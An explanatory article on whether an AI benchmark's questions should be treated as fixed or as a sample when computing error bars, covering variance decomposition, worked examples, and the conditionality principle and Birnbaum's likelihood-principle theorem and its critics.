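# Treating an AI benchmark's test set as fixed or as a sample

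## What a benchmark score can estimate

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the team that runs the mathematics evaluation site MathArena, broadly defines it as a set of samples plus a protocol that scores a model's performance on them. Each sample is a question in a loose sense, such as a multiple-choice item in chemistry, an olympiad problem, or a software fault that an AI agent has to repair. A run is one attempt by a model at one question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually pick each piece of their output at random from likely continuations, so repeated runs on the same question can produce different answers. The score is the average result over all questions and runs, which is the percentage right if every answer is marked either right or wrong.

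If a developer publishes a score of 70% on a benchmark of a few hundred questions, a reader may take it to mean that the model gets about 70% of those questions right, or may take it as an estimate of how the model would do on questions of that kind in general. The two readings need different error bars, and the difference is often large. Choosing between them also involves a dispute in statistics that is much older than language models, over whether to calculate uncertainty with the observed features of an experiment held fixed or to average over everything the design of the experiment could have produced.

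### The two targets

Number the questions from 1 to N, and write pᵢ for the probability that the model answers question i correctly on a single run. Fixed-benchmark accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the questions in the benchmark:

F = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

The score would settle at F if someone kept running the model on the same N questions for ever. Population accuracy needs one more ingredient, a wider population from which the N questions supposedly come. It is the average success probability over that population:

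μ = E[p]

A benchmark score can estimate two things: a model's accuracy on the questions in the test set, or its accuracy on a larger population of questions from which the test set is treated as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this population a super-population and describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

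*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses an older pair of machine learning terms, separating empirical error, a model's average error on the evaluation data, from expected error. These terms do not quite correspond to F and μ. A conventional image classifier gives one answer per image, so its empirical error is its error on the fixed benchmark, and only its expected error has to be estimated. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so its observed score, S, can differ from F, which in turn differs from μ because of which questions were sampled.

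### Intervals and coverage

The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over repetitions of the evaluation. A 95% confidence interval is commonly the score plus or minus a margin of 1.96 standard errors. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and built a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, a share called the procedure's coverage. The Bayesian counterpart is a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the probability an analyst assigns to the unknown value after seeing the data.

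The two kinds of interval rest on different views of probability. For a frequentist, the probability of an event is the share of repetitions in which it happens. A model's true accuracy is unknown but does not vary over repetitions, so the frequentist attaches probability to the procedure that produced the interval. For a Bayesian, probability measures how confident one should be in a claim given what one knows, so an unknown accuracy can have a probability distribution. The Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, updates it on the data and takes the interval from the resulting posterior.

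In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that the distinction between Bayesian and frequentist intervals is largely irrelevant to practical decisions, because the two are typically the same on large datasets. This is fair if both analysts are estimating the same quantity. But a Bayesian still has to specify whether the posterior is for F or for μ, and a frequentist has to specify whether repeating the evaluation means only new runs on the same questions or new questions as well.

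### The variance of a score

Suppose the model makes R runs on each of the N questions, and that runs on the same question are independent. A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The average of that quantity over questions is the within-question variance, W. With the questions held fixed, the mean of R runs on question i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R, and averaging over all N questions gives

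Var(S | questions) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R = W/(NR)

The differences between the pᵢ add no noise to the score, because a hard question stays hard and lowers the score by the same amount in every repetition.

Now let the questions vary too, as N independent draws from the population. By the law of total variance, the variance of S is the average of its variance for a given set of questions, plus the variance across sets of its expected value. The first part is W/(NR) again (strictly, W is now an average over the population and no longer over the benchmark). For the second part, the expected value of S on a given set is F, and F is an average of N independent draws of p. Its variance is therefore B/N, where B is the between-question variance, the variance of p across the population. Together:

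Var(S) = B/N + W/(NR) = (B + W/R)/N

Miller derives this decomposition, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part due to the choice of questions "data noise" and the part due to the runs "prediction noise". For example, *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions with graded scores, had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.15 due to the questions. Adding the variances and taking the square root gives a total of 0.17.

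Running each question more times shrinks only the W term, while adding questions shrinks both terms. When answers are marked right or wrong, B + W = μ(1 − μ), so at a given accuracy μ, a model whose results vary less from run to run on the same question must have accuracy that varies more across questions.

### Two hundred questions, five runs each

Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 200 questions five times and scores 70%, with a between-question variance of 0.15 and a within-question variance of 0.06. The two variances sum to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, as they must. A model would match these numbers exactly if it always got 116 questions right, always got 36 wrong, and had a 50% chance of getting each of the other 48 right.

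The variance of fixed-benchmark accuracy is 0.06/1,000 = 0.00006, which gives a standard error of 0.77 percentage points and a 95% margin of 1.5 points. All of this variance comes from the 48 coin-toss questions.

The variance for population accuracy is (0.15 + 0.06/5)/200 = 0.00081, which gives a standard error of 2.85 points and a margin of error of 5.6 points. Another 200 questions from the same source might include 125 that the model always gets right, or 105, and five runs on each of the present 200 give little information about this variation.

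Treating the 1,000 answers as independent observations gives a variance of 0.21/1,000 = 0.00021 and a margin of 2.8 points, which is too narrow for population accuracy and too wide for fixed-benchmark accuracy. The margin is too narrow for the population because the calculation counts five answers to one question as five separate pieces of evidence, though on 152 of the 200 questions the last four answers only repeat the first. The calculation also treats the stable gap between easy and hard questions as noise, which makes the margin too wide for the fixed benchmark. Over repetitions with new questions, this pooled "95%" interval would capture population accuracy about 68% of the time. Over repetitions with the same questions, it would capture fixed-benchmark accuracy more than 99.9% of the time. The 1.5-point interval would capture population accuracy about 41% of the time.

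Real models behave much like this invented one. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. For the median model, pooling gave intervals that were 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The corresponding factors in the invented example are 1.96 and 1.87. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

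*Beyond Benchmarks* tested five kinds of interval by holding each benchmark fixed and simulating 1,000 re-evaluations with four runs per question. The pooled interval did best. At a nominal 95%, it contained fixed-benchmark accuracy 95.99% of the time, although the formulas above suggest it should be too wide. Two errors probably offset the extra width. The simulation took its success probabilities from a fitted statistical model, which tends to smooth away differences between questions and so makes the pooled interval's extra width look smaller than it is. Several of the benchmarks also have only a few dozen questions, and the best models score close to 100% on some of them, where the usual normal interval can become far too short. The result is decent evidence that pooling did little harm to that site's fixed-benchmark intervals on average, but weak evidence for pooling in general.

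In the same test, even the correct formula gave an interval with only 87.75% coverage when it was computed from each question's own results. This is partly because, with four runs, p̂(1 − p̂) understates the true p(1 − p) by a quarter on average. That bias alone would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 91%. Zhou and colleagues remove it by multiplying by R/(R − 1). They then obtain B by subtracting the estimate of W/R from the variance of the question averages.

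The factor 1.96 also needs care because it relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many observations are roughly normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on this theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but understate the uncertainty on small ones. They set the threshold at "a few hundred" questions, so this becomes a concern at about 200 questions.

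### One run, many runs, and a model that never varies

The table gives the 95% margins, in percentage points, for the same 200 questions and the same 70% score.

| Runs per question | Fixed-benchmark accuracy | Population accuracy | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 5, with identical answers every time | 0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

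With one run per question, the pooled margin and the population margin are the same. The fixed-benchmark margin is 3.4 points, but it can't be calculated from one run. If the model gets a question right half the time and happened to get it right on this run, the result looks the same as for a question it always gets right, so evaluators can estimate only the sum of the two variances, 0.21. Evaluators who want the narrower margin need to run at least some questions more than once. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two variances separately.

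Further runs do little to narrow the population margin, which cannot fall below 5.4 points here. Even unlimited runs would only divide the variance of a single run by 1 + W/B. That factor is 1.4 in the example, and Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 1.34, so repetition would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. Repetition helps more on a benchmark whose questions are spread more evenly from easy to hard. In Miller's illustration, the success probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, so W is twice B and enough runs remove two thirds of the variance.

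If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, W is zero, B is the full 0.21, and the score is exactly the fixed-benchmark accuracy. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to select studies for literature reviews, takes this view of an evaluation that includes every abstract in a review, calling sampling error "meaningless" because the data are the complete population. In the example, the population margin is still 6.4 points, however often the evaluators repeat the test. Pooling the repeated answers would wrongly shrink it to 2.8 points with five copies of each answer and 0.6 with a hundred, even though the copies add no new information.

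Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case in which a model never solves half the problems and always solves the other half. The score is 50% on every repetition, yet the width of an interval that assumes freshly drawn problems shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of problems. Wang describes two models whose answers never vary, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. The second model certainly did better on those 100 questions. But a new set of 100 would typically change either count by about 5, so a lead of 2 is no reason to expect the second model to do better on other questions.

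Strict repeatability is an idealisation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, sampling, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. Developers can get closer to repeatability by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, but Miller advises against doing so merely to reduce noise. In his true-or-false example with uniform probabilities, temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1. This lowers the within-question variance from 1/6 to 0 but raises the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to the same questions can no longer reduce it. The fixed-benchmark margin of error falls to zero, but the score then describes the model at a temperature its users may never choose.

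### Which margin belongs beside the score

Published error bars do not all measure the same uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 0.55 ± 0.03 (one standard error) after 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. That bar is too wide to reflect only uncertainty about the score on those 198 questions, because even if every answer were a coin toss, 16 runs would bring the fixed-benchmark standard error below 0.01. Anthropic has labelled some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", according to Arawjo, who complains that the label leaves unclear what the company computed. Bootstrapping means recalculating a score on random redraws of the data. Redrawing within problems most naturally means keeping the same problems, which would make these fixed-benchmark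 bars. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, remarked in a comment quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) that with several topics, 150 questions and ten samples per question, even "sample size" can be ambiguous.

The developer with the 200-question benchmark could report 70 ± 1.5 or 70 ± 5.6. Each is correct for its own target, so the purpose of the evaluation could decide between them. In statistical theory, the conditionality principle has seemed to offer a stronger basis for choosing. It holds that inference should use only the experiment actually performed, not others that chance might have selected. The developer knows which 200 questions the model answered. If the selection of questions carries no information about the model's ability (statisticians call such a feature ancillary), the principle appears to require treating those questions as fixed. The between-question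 variance then drops out, and the margin is 1.5 points.

When the questions are held fixed, F can still differ from μ, but the difference is a fixed error of unknown size rather than noise with a calculable spread. A margin of error that leaves out this error does not help a reader who wants to know about other questions. The dispute is over whether the principle can determine which quantity to estimate, or only governs the calculation once someone has chosen the quantity.

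## The conditionality principle and Birnbaum's theorem

### Two instruments and a coin

The standard example of conditioning comes from a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. A scientist wants to measure a quantity θ and has two instruments, one precise and one very noisy. She tosses a fair coin to choose one, takes a single reading with it, and has to report how uncertain the reading is. She could use the error of the instrument she chose, or the average error of the whole procedure over both outcomes of the coin toss.

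Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, give a numerical example of this choice. The precise instrument has a standard deviation of σ and the noisy one 100σ, and the scientist tests whether θ is zero with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If she conditions on the instrument, she rejects zero when the reading is more than 1.96σ from zero on the precise instrument, or 196σ on the noisy one, so the risk is 5% with either. If the risk only has to average 5% over the coin flip, she can set the thresholds at 5σ and 164σ. The risk is then almost zero with the precise instrument and 10% with the noisy one.

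In return, the averaged rule detects large effects more often. When θ is 100σ, it rejects θ = 0 63% of the time overall, against 59% for the conditional rule. But when θ is 3σ, it rejects about 6% of the time, against 45% for the conditional rule, so Craiu and colleagues overstate its advantage when they credit it with the greatest power against every alternative.

Now suppose the evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a huge bank if the coin lands heads and 10,000 if it lands tails. The model answers each question once, and its true accuracy over the bank is 50%. The standard error is 5 points with the small set and 0.5 with the large one. If she always uses a margin of 8.2 points, it covers the true accuracy 95% of the time overall, but 90% of the time with the small set and practically always with the large one. If she instead conditions on the size of the set, she reports a margin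 of 9.8 points for the small set and 1.0 for the large one, and each has 95% coverage.

Margins of 8.4 and 1.4 points also give 95% coverage overall, and their average is 4.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the conditional pair. Someone who has to fix a procedure before the coin lands, and who cares only about its average performance, should prefer these margins. Lehmann and Romano make the general point in a textbook passage that Mayo (2014) quotes in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*. They say that nothing in Neyman–Pearson theory, the standard frequentist account of tests and intervals, rules out the procedure that does best on average, and they think the choice depends on context.

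Most statisticians still condition here. After the coin toss, the evaluator knows which set produced the score, and a reader wants to know how far to trust that score. Cox argued that a repetition might well use a different instrument, but that this "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" from a known one. Conditioning also preserves the overall coverage that frequentists require, because an interval that covers the true value 95% of the time with each set also covers it 95% of the time overall.

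### Ancillarity, sufficiency and likelihood

The result of the coin toss is an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose probability distribution doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Heads has probability one half whatever the model's accuracy, so the toss alone carries no information about accuracy, but it does show how precisely the rest of the data measure it.

The weak conditionality principle covers cases like Cox's, in which a random device unrelated to the unknown quantity picks one of several experiments and the analyst knows which one. It holds that the evidence is the same as if that experiment had been the only one available. The strong conditionality principle extends this to any ancillary statistic within a single experiment, whether or not a physical device produced it. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, give an artificial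 example with two readings, each 0 or 1. Each reading alone is 0 half the time whatever the parameter, but the two agree with probability 20% under one parameter value and 60% under the other. Each reading is therefore ancillary, even though no random device chose between experiments, and the strong principle permits conditioning on either.

A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the distribution of the data, given the statistic's value, doesn't depend on that quantity. In a test of 12 questions drawn at random from the bank, the number of right answers is sufficient for accuracy because, given 9 right answers, every order of the 9 right and 3 wrong answers is equally probable whatever the accuracy. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both.

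The likelihood function is the probability of the observed data, written as a function of the unknown parameter. The likelihood principle holds that this function contains all the evidence the data provide about the parameter. Two results, possibly from different experiments, therefore carry the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihood functions for it differ only by a constant factor. Some writers, including Mayo, call this the strong likelihood principle. All these principles take the statistical model as given, so someone who accepts them can still check whether the model fits.

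### Nine right, three wrong

The likelihood principle conflicts with ordinary significance tests even on very small datasets. Suppose a model gets 9 questions right and 3 wrong, including the last, and an evaluator tests whether its accuracy is above 50%. The one-sided p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if its accuracy were exactly 50%.

If the evaluator planned to ask 12 questions, the results at least this favourable are 9, 10, 11 or 12 right answers, which have a total probability of 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third error, a result is at least this favourable when the third error comes on question 12 or later. This means at most two errors in the first 11 questions, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is significant only if she planned to stop at the third error, even though the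 answers are the same under both plans.

If p is the accuracy, the likelihood is 220p⁹(1 − p)³ for the planned test of 12 questions and 55p⁹(1 − p)³ for the test that stops at the third error. The constants count the possible orders of right and wrong answers, and they differ because the stopped test has to end with a wrong answer. The likelihood functions are proportional, so the evidence is the same under the likelihood principle. A Bayesian analysis satisfies the likelihood principle automatically. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that accuracy is below 50% is 4.6% under either plan.

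Defenders of the likelihood principle find it absurd that evidence should depend on what the evaluator would have done after a different answer. Frequentists reply with a more extreme stopping rule. In Mayo's version, an experimenter keeps sampling until the average exceeds zero by 1.96 standard errors. Even if the true mean is zero, she is certain to get there eventually. If she stops after 169 observations, the likelihood principle gives her result exactly the standing of one from a sample of 169 fixed in advance. Cox thought this enough to refute the principle. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, whose 1988 monograph defends it, instead blame the frequentist measure of evidence for being so easy to manipulate. (A related worry arises when developers keep revising a model until its score on a test set looks good.)

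### Birnbaum's proof

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published an argument that the likelihood principle follows from weak conditionality and sufficiency. This was startling because many frequentists accepted both principles, while their tests and intervals violate the likelihood principle. Ev(E, x) denotes the evidence about accuracy that result x of experiment E provides. The proof, applied to the 12 answers, runs as follows.

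1. Imagine that a fair coin had chosen between the planned test and the stopped test. A record of this mixed experiment states which test the coin chose and how it came out. The record "planned test, 9 of 12 right" has probability 110p⁹(1 − p)³, half of what it was without the coin. The record "stopped test, third error on question 12" has probability 27.5p⁹(1 − p)³.
2. Define a statistic T that takes one shared value for these two records and a separate value for every other record. When T takes the shared value, the probability that the planned test produced it is 110/137.5, or 80%, whatever p is. Learning which test it was would add nothing about p, so T is sufficient.
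3. By the sufficiency principle, the two records carry the same evidence within the mixed experiment.
4. By weak conditionality, each record carries the same evidence as the corresponding result of the test it came from, with no coin involved.
5. Joining these equalities gives

Ev(planned, 9 of 12) = Ev(mixed, planned record) = Ev(mixed, stopped record) = Ev(stopped, question 12)

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. If it is right, 0.073 and 0.033 cannot both be measures of the evidence.

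P-values violate either sufficiency or conditionality, depending on how the evaluator treats the coin toss. Suppose the toss had really happened. If she conditions on it, she reports 0.073 after the planned test and 0.033 after the stopped one. The two records share a value of T, so reporting different p-values for them violates sufficiency. If she averages over the toss instead, she reports 0.053 for both records. This satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality, because 0.053 differs from what she would report for either test on its own.

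One response is to restrict the principles so that they can't be combined in this way. As Mayo recounts, Kalbfleisch would condition on the experiment before applying sufficiency, by which point the two records are no longer results of one experiment. Durbin would apply sufficiency first and allow conditioning only on what remains after that reduction. This rules out conditioning on the coin toss, because T has merged heads and tails. Either order blocks the proof, though both restrictions may be ad hoc.

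### Mayo and her critics

Mayo, a philosopher of science, rejects the proof without restricting the principles. On her account, weak conditionality is the instruction to use the experiment that produced the result, once you know which one it was, and not the mixture. The sufficiency step calculates within the mixture, where both records get 0.053. The conditionality step rules out that calculation and requires 0.033 for the stopped test. The two steps can agree only if conditioning makes no difference, and assuming that it never does amounts to assuming the likelihood principle. She therefore concludes that the argument is either unsound or circular.

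*Statistical Science* printed Mayo's paper with several replies, including three titled *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, by Dawid (2014), Bjørnstad (2014) and Evans (2014). Dawid objects that Mayo has replaced Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one. Birnbaum's principle states that the evidence in a mixture equals the evidence in its component. This relation is symmetric and doesn't specify what form the evidence takes. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from sufficiency and Mayo's instruction, but he considers this irrelevant to Birnbaum's theorem.

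Bjørnstad responds to a different objection of Mayo's, that T discards the information about which experiment took place and gives a result from a test nobody ran. He answers that T need not refer to the other test, because its shared value could instead be the proportion of successes, which is the same in both tests. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, also judge the proof correct, and attribute Mayo's conclusion to a sufficiency principle that differs from the usual one.

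In her *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, which requires the evidence to be the same "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment". She reads this as the instruction not to average. She grants that one can view the entailment from the two principles to the likelihood principle as a theorem, but denies that anyone can go on to assert the likelihood principle itself without begging the question.

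Dawid has the stronger argument on the logic. If each result has a single evidential value, and the equalities in steps 3 and 4 both hold, the conclusion follows directly. Mayo keeps both principles only by letting the same result have one value inside the mixture and another outside it, which Birnbaum's notation doesn't allow. But her objection identifies a choice that the notation hides. Someone persuaded by Cox's example has agreed to use the error of the instrument in hand. They have not yet agreed that evidence is a single value that stays the same when an analyst imagines a coin toss that never happened and applies sufficiency to the resulting mixture.

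Birnbaum came to a similar view of his own theorem. In 1975 he wrote that adopting an "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". By 1968 he had already limited the likelihood principle to cases with only two possible parameter values, both named in advance, because in other cases it could permit seriously misleading interpretations with high probability. He replaced it with what he called the confidence concept, which holds that a plausible notion of evidence should rarely yield strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and should do so much more often when the hypothesis is true.

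The philosopher Ian Hacking, who formulated the related law of likelihood in 1965, had also turned away from likelihood by 1972, influenced by a variant of one of Birnbaum's counter-examples. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'* (2015) recounts this history but disputes that the principle has the damaging consequences claimed for it. Birnbaum preferred giving up a premise to accepting his theorem's conclusion, but neither his change of mind nor Hacking's shows an error in the proof.

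### The premise Evans found missing

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, also criticises the theorem. He is a Bayesian and does not object to methods that satisfy the likelihood principle, but he thinks the theorem is misstated. He treats each principle as a relation, meaning the set of pairs of results that are equivalent under that principle. The conditionality relation is not transitive, so it can link A to B and B to C without linking A to C.

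Sufficiency and conditionality together make fewer pairs equivalent than the likelihood principle does. Birnbaum's proof gets the remaining pairs by chaining equivalences together. On Evans's reading, the proof shows that anyone who accepts sufficiency, conditionality and every equivalence generated by chaining the two must accept the likelihood principle. Evans sees no good reason to accept the chained equivalences. He also shows that chains of conditionality alone generate the whole likelihood principle if conditioning on any ancillary statistic is allowed, so sufficiency isn't needed and the problem lies in this strong form of conditionality.

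Peña and Berger reply that the gap appears only because Evans leaves out the function Ev. If "carries the same evidence" means "has the same value of Ev", then the relation is transitive, just as "has the same height" is. That is correct, and the disagreement is then about whether such a function exists. Evans's position becomes a doubt that conditionality, as usually stated, describes sameness of any kind.

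### When there is more than one ancillary

His doubt rests on a known problem with ancillary statistics. An experiment can have several of them, and conditioning on different ones can lead to conflicting inferences, with no larger ancillary that contains them all. *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (Evans and Frangakis, 2022) illustrates this with an experiment that has four possible outcomes and two possible parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂.

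| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under θ₁ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Probability under θ₂ | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Outcomes 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 1/3 under either parameter value, so whether the outcome falls in that pair is ancillary. Outcomes 1 and 3 have a combined probability of 1/2 under either value, so whether the outcome falls in that pair is also ancillary. Suppose outcome 1 occurs. The maximum likelihood estimate is θ₁, because outcome 1 is more probable under θ₁. Conditional on the pair {1, 2}, the estimation method picks the true value with probability 1/2 if θ₁ is true and 3/4 if θ₂ is true. Conditional on the pair {1, 3}, those probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6. Conditioning on both pairs leaves only outcome 1, whose probability depends on the parameter. The strong principle therefore supports two different statements of reliability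 for the same result and provides no way to choose between them.

Evans and Frangakis propose conditioning only on stable ancillaries, which are those that would remain ancillary whatever distribution any other ancillary had. They reason that the distribution of an ancillary is supposed to be irrelevant, so changing it shouldn't turn another ancillary into evidence. In the example, it does, because if the pair {1, 2} had probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, with the proportions within each pair unchanged, the pair {1, 3} would have probability 1/2 under θ₁ but 7/16 under θ₂. Neither pair is stable, so by their rule the analyst should condition on neither.

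Every experiment has a single largest stable ancillary, which Debabrata Basu identified in 1959 and named the laminal ancillary. If the conditionality principle allows conditioning only on this ancillary, the equivalences it creates are transitive, and it no longer implies the likelihood principle, with or without sufficiency. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) also accepts a modified conditionality principle that does not lead to the likelihood principle. However, the laminal ancillary is often trivial, as in the four-outcome example, and the analyst then does not condition at all.

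This problem doesn't arise in Cox's example, where the coin is the only non-trivial ancillary, so the restricted principle still requires the scientist to condition on it. But Evans points to other examples in which conditioning seems essential for a sensible answer and no physical randomisation corresponds to the ancillary. The weak principle doesn't apply to those cases, and conditioning on a trivial laminal ancillary wouldn't help either.

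Mayo objects more generally to repairs of this kind, because a weakened principle may still imply too much of the likelihood principle for a frequentist to accept. Birnbaum made the same complaint about Durbin's version. Dawid, who is on the opposite side of the debate, similarly suggests that stopping rules may still be irrelevant under a weakened principle.

### What the computer has checked

In September 2026 Lincovil Curivil and Patriota registered a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, helped with the formal proofs, and the authors checked that these match the text of the paper. Lean certifies counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper, as well as a theorem about statistical procedures. A procedure here is any rule that turns an experiment and its result into an output such as an estimate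 or a p-value. Under this theorem, the procedures that respect conditionality are exactly those that respect the likelihood principle. When there are at least two possible parameter values, they form a strictly smaller class than the procedures that respect sufficiency.

The likelihood-ratio p-value violates the likelihood principle. In one of the paper's examples, two results have proportional likelihoods but p-values of 0.1 and 0.2. The paper also proves that this p-value always respects sufficiency, so by Birnbaum's theorem it must violate conditionality.

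The proof uses the strong version of conditionality, which allows conditioning on any ancillary, and connects any two results with proportional likelihoods through a chain of four conditioning steps. For the 12 answers, it uses an artificial experiment that runs the planned test with probability 1/10 and otherwise produces one of two dummy outcomes. The probabilities of the dummies vary with the accuracy so that the event "9 of 12 right, or the first dummy" always has probability 1/2. That event is therefore ancillary, and so is the event that the planned test takes place.

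Conditioning on the planned test taking place gives back the planned test, which is one link in the chain. Conditioning on the other event gives an experiment with only two outcomes, one of which, "9 of 12 right", has probability 44p⁹(1 − p)³. Applying the same construction to the stopped test, this time run with probability 2/5, leads to the same two-outcome experiment in two more steps. This completes the chain between the planned and stopped tests without using sufficiency.

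No evaluator would run these artificial experiments, and a more cautious person can reject the argument at this step. Someone who conditions only on the randomising device that an experiment actually used can accept that the planned test is a component of the artificial experiment, but refuse to treat the event involving the dummy as if it were a coin toss.

The proof assumes finitely many possible results and parameter values. It also spells out how outcomes in one experiment correspond to outcomes in another, which Evans had left implicit. The 12-answer example doesn't meet the finiteness assumptions, because a test that ends at the third error could go on forever and accuracy can take any value from 0 to 1. Capping the test at 1,000 questions and measuring accuracy in steps of a tenth of a percentage point would satisfy them without changing either p-value. So the restriction to finite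 models matters little in practice.

The formal proof leaves no reasonable doubt about the chain of equalities in finite models. It does not settle whether it is justified to represent evidence by a single function Ev that has equal values for any two results that conditionality links. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota acknowledge this, and note that some statisticians would replace the equalities with an ordering, in which conditioning refines the evidence rather than merely preserving it. A proof checker cannot resolve this dispute, because it is about whether the definitions fit what people mean by evidence.

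### How far Cox's example reaches

Accepting Cox's example commits a statistician to much less than the likelihood principle. The evaluator whose coin toss led her to use 100 questions reports a margin of error of 9.8 points because she conditions on the size of the set. She still calculates that margin by imagining other draws of 100 questions from the bank. Under the likelihood principle, scores she didn't observe are irrelevant to the evidence, and so is coverage. A frequentist can consistently accept conditioning in Cox's example and reject the likelihood principle by giving up sufficiency across mixtures, by limiting which ancillaries count, or by denying that evidence is a single value of the kind Birnbaum assumed.

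One can even accept the likelihood principle and keep using frequentist methods. In Gandenberger and Hennig's *U-PHIL* (2013), Gandenberger defends Birnbaum's proof but argues that a frequentist can grant that two results are equivalent as evidence and still put control of long-run error rates first. In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger derives the principle differently, to avoid two of the standard replies to Birnbaum, and again urges caution in using such proofs against frequentist methods. Bjørnstad similarly holds that the likelihood principle concerns the evidence in the data at hand and not the evaluation of methods, but adds that frequentist considerations are then not enough to assess the uncertainty in a particular result. Mayo rejects this separation of evidence from the evaluation of methods, because she holds that a result is good evidence only if the method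 behind it would probably have exposed an error if there were one.

Cox's example establishes that a benchmark's margin of error should reflect the number of questions actually asked. Conditioning on which questions were asked takes a further argument. A random draw of questions is ancillary too, which is why the strong principle seemed to support the fixed-benchmark margin. But Cox's two instruments measure the same θ, and the coin affects only how precisely. Different sets of questions have different fixed-benchmark accuracies, so if that is the target, the draw changes the quantity being measured. Every principle in this debate compares results that bear on the same parameter, so none can be applied until the evaluator has said whether she wants the model's accuracy on these questions or on the whole bank. Vovk also disputes that conditioning is the right policy when the aim is to predict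 new cases.

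## The case for treating the questions as fixed

A principle about conditioning doesn't determine which accuracy an evaluator should estimate, so the case for treating the benchmark as fixed has to start from how people run evaluations. Usually somebody writes or collects N questions, without drawing them at random, then publishes them and tests every model on all of them. Anyone who repeats the evaluation uses the same N questions, and only the model's output changes, because the software picks its text at random. The term B/N in the variance of a score comes from treating the questions as N independent draws from a population, so if no such draw took place, B/N is the variance from a sampling step that didn't occur.

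Zhou and colleagues tested the 100 most recent free public problems on LeetCode on 22 March 2026. They describe this set as a census of one window of time, not a random draw, and say that treating their results as estimates for a wider population is an idealisation. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, add that curated test suites often include adversarial and edge cases and need not represent any wider population of user queries.

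A fixed-benchmark interval is also easier to check. An evaluator who doubts it can run the model many more times on the same questions and see what value the average score converges to. Checking a population interval requires new questions from the same source, and few benchmarks have a source that could keep supplying them.

### Who needs the score on these questions

According to Ye, the fixed benchmark is the right target for three purposes: reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a finite collection such as an item bank (a store of test questions). NIST also treats benchmark accuracy as a target in its own right.

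Some evaluators of coding agents already treat the tasks as fixed. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which compares configurations of an agent on a cheap subset of tasks, measures only run-to-run randomness, by repeatedly drawing one of four published outcomes for each task. The paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, based its confidence intervals on the same kind of variation, according to Wang, who thinks this was a mistake. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public runs per task, which is enough to calculate such an interval.

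For two models on the same fixed questions, the variance of the difference in their scores is the sum of their fixed-benchmark variances, (W₁ + W₂)/(NR). If the 70% model from the 200-question example were compared with another model that had the same within-question variance, with five runs each, a gap of more than about 2.1 points would distinguish the two models on those questions.

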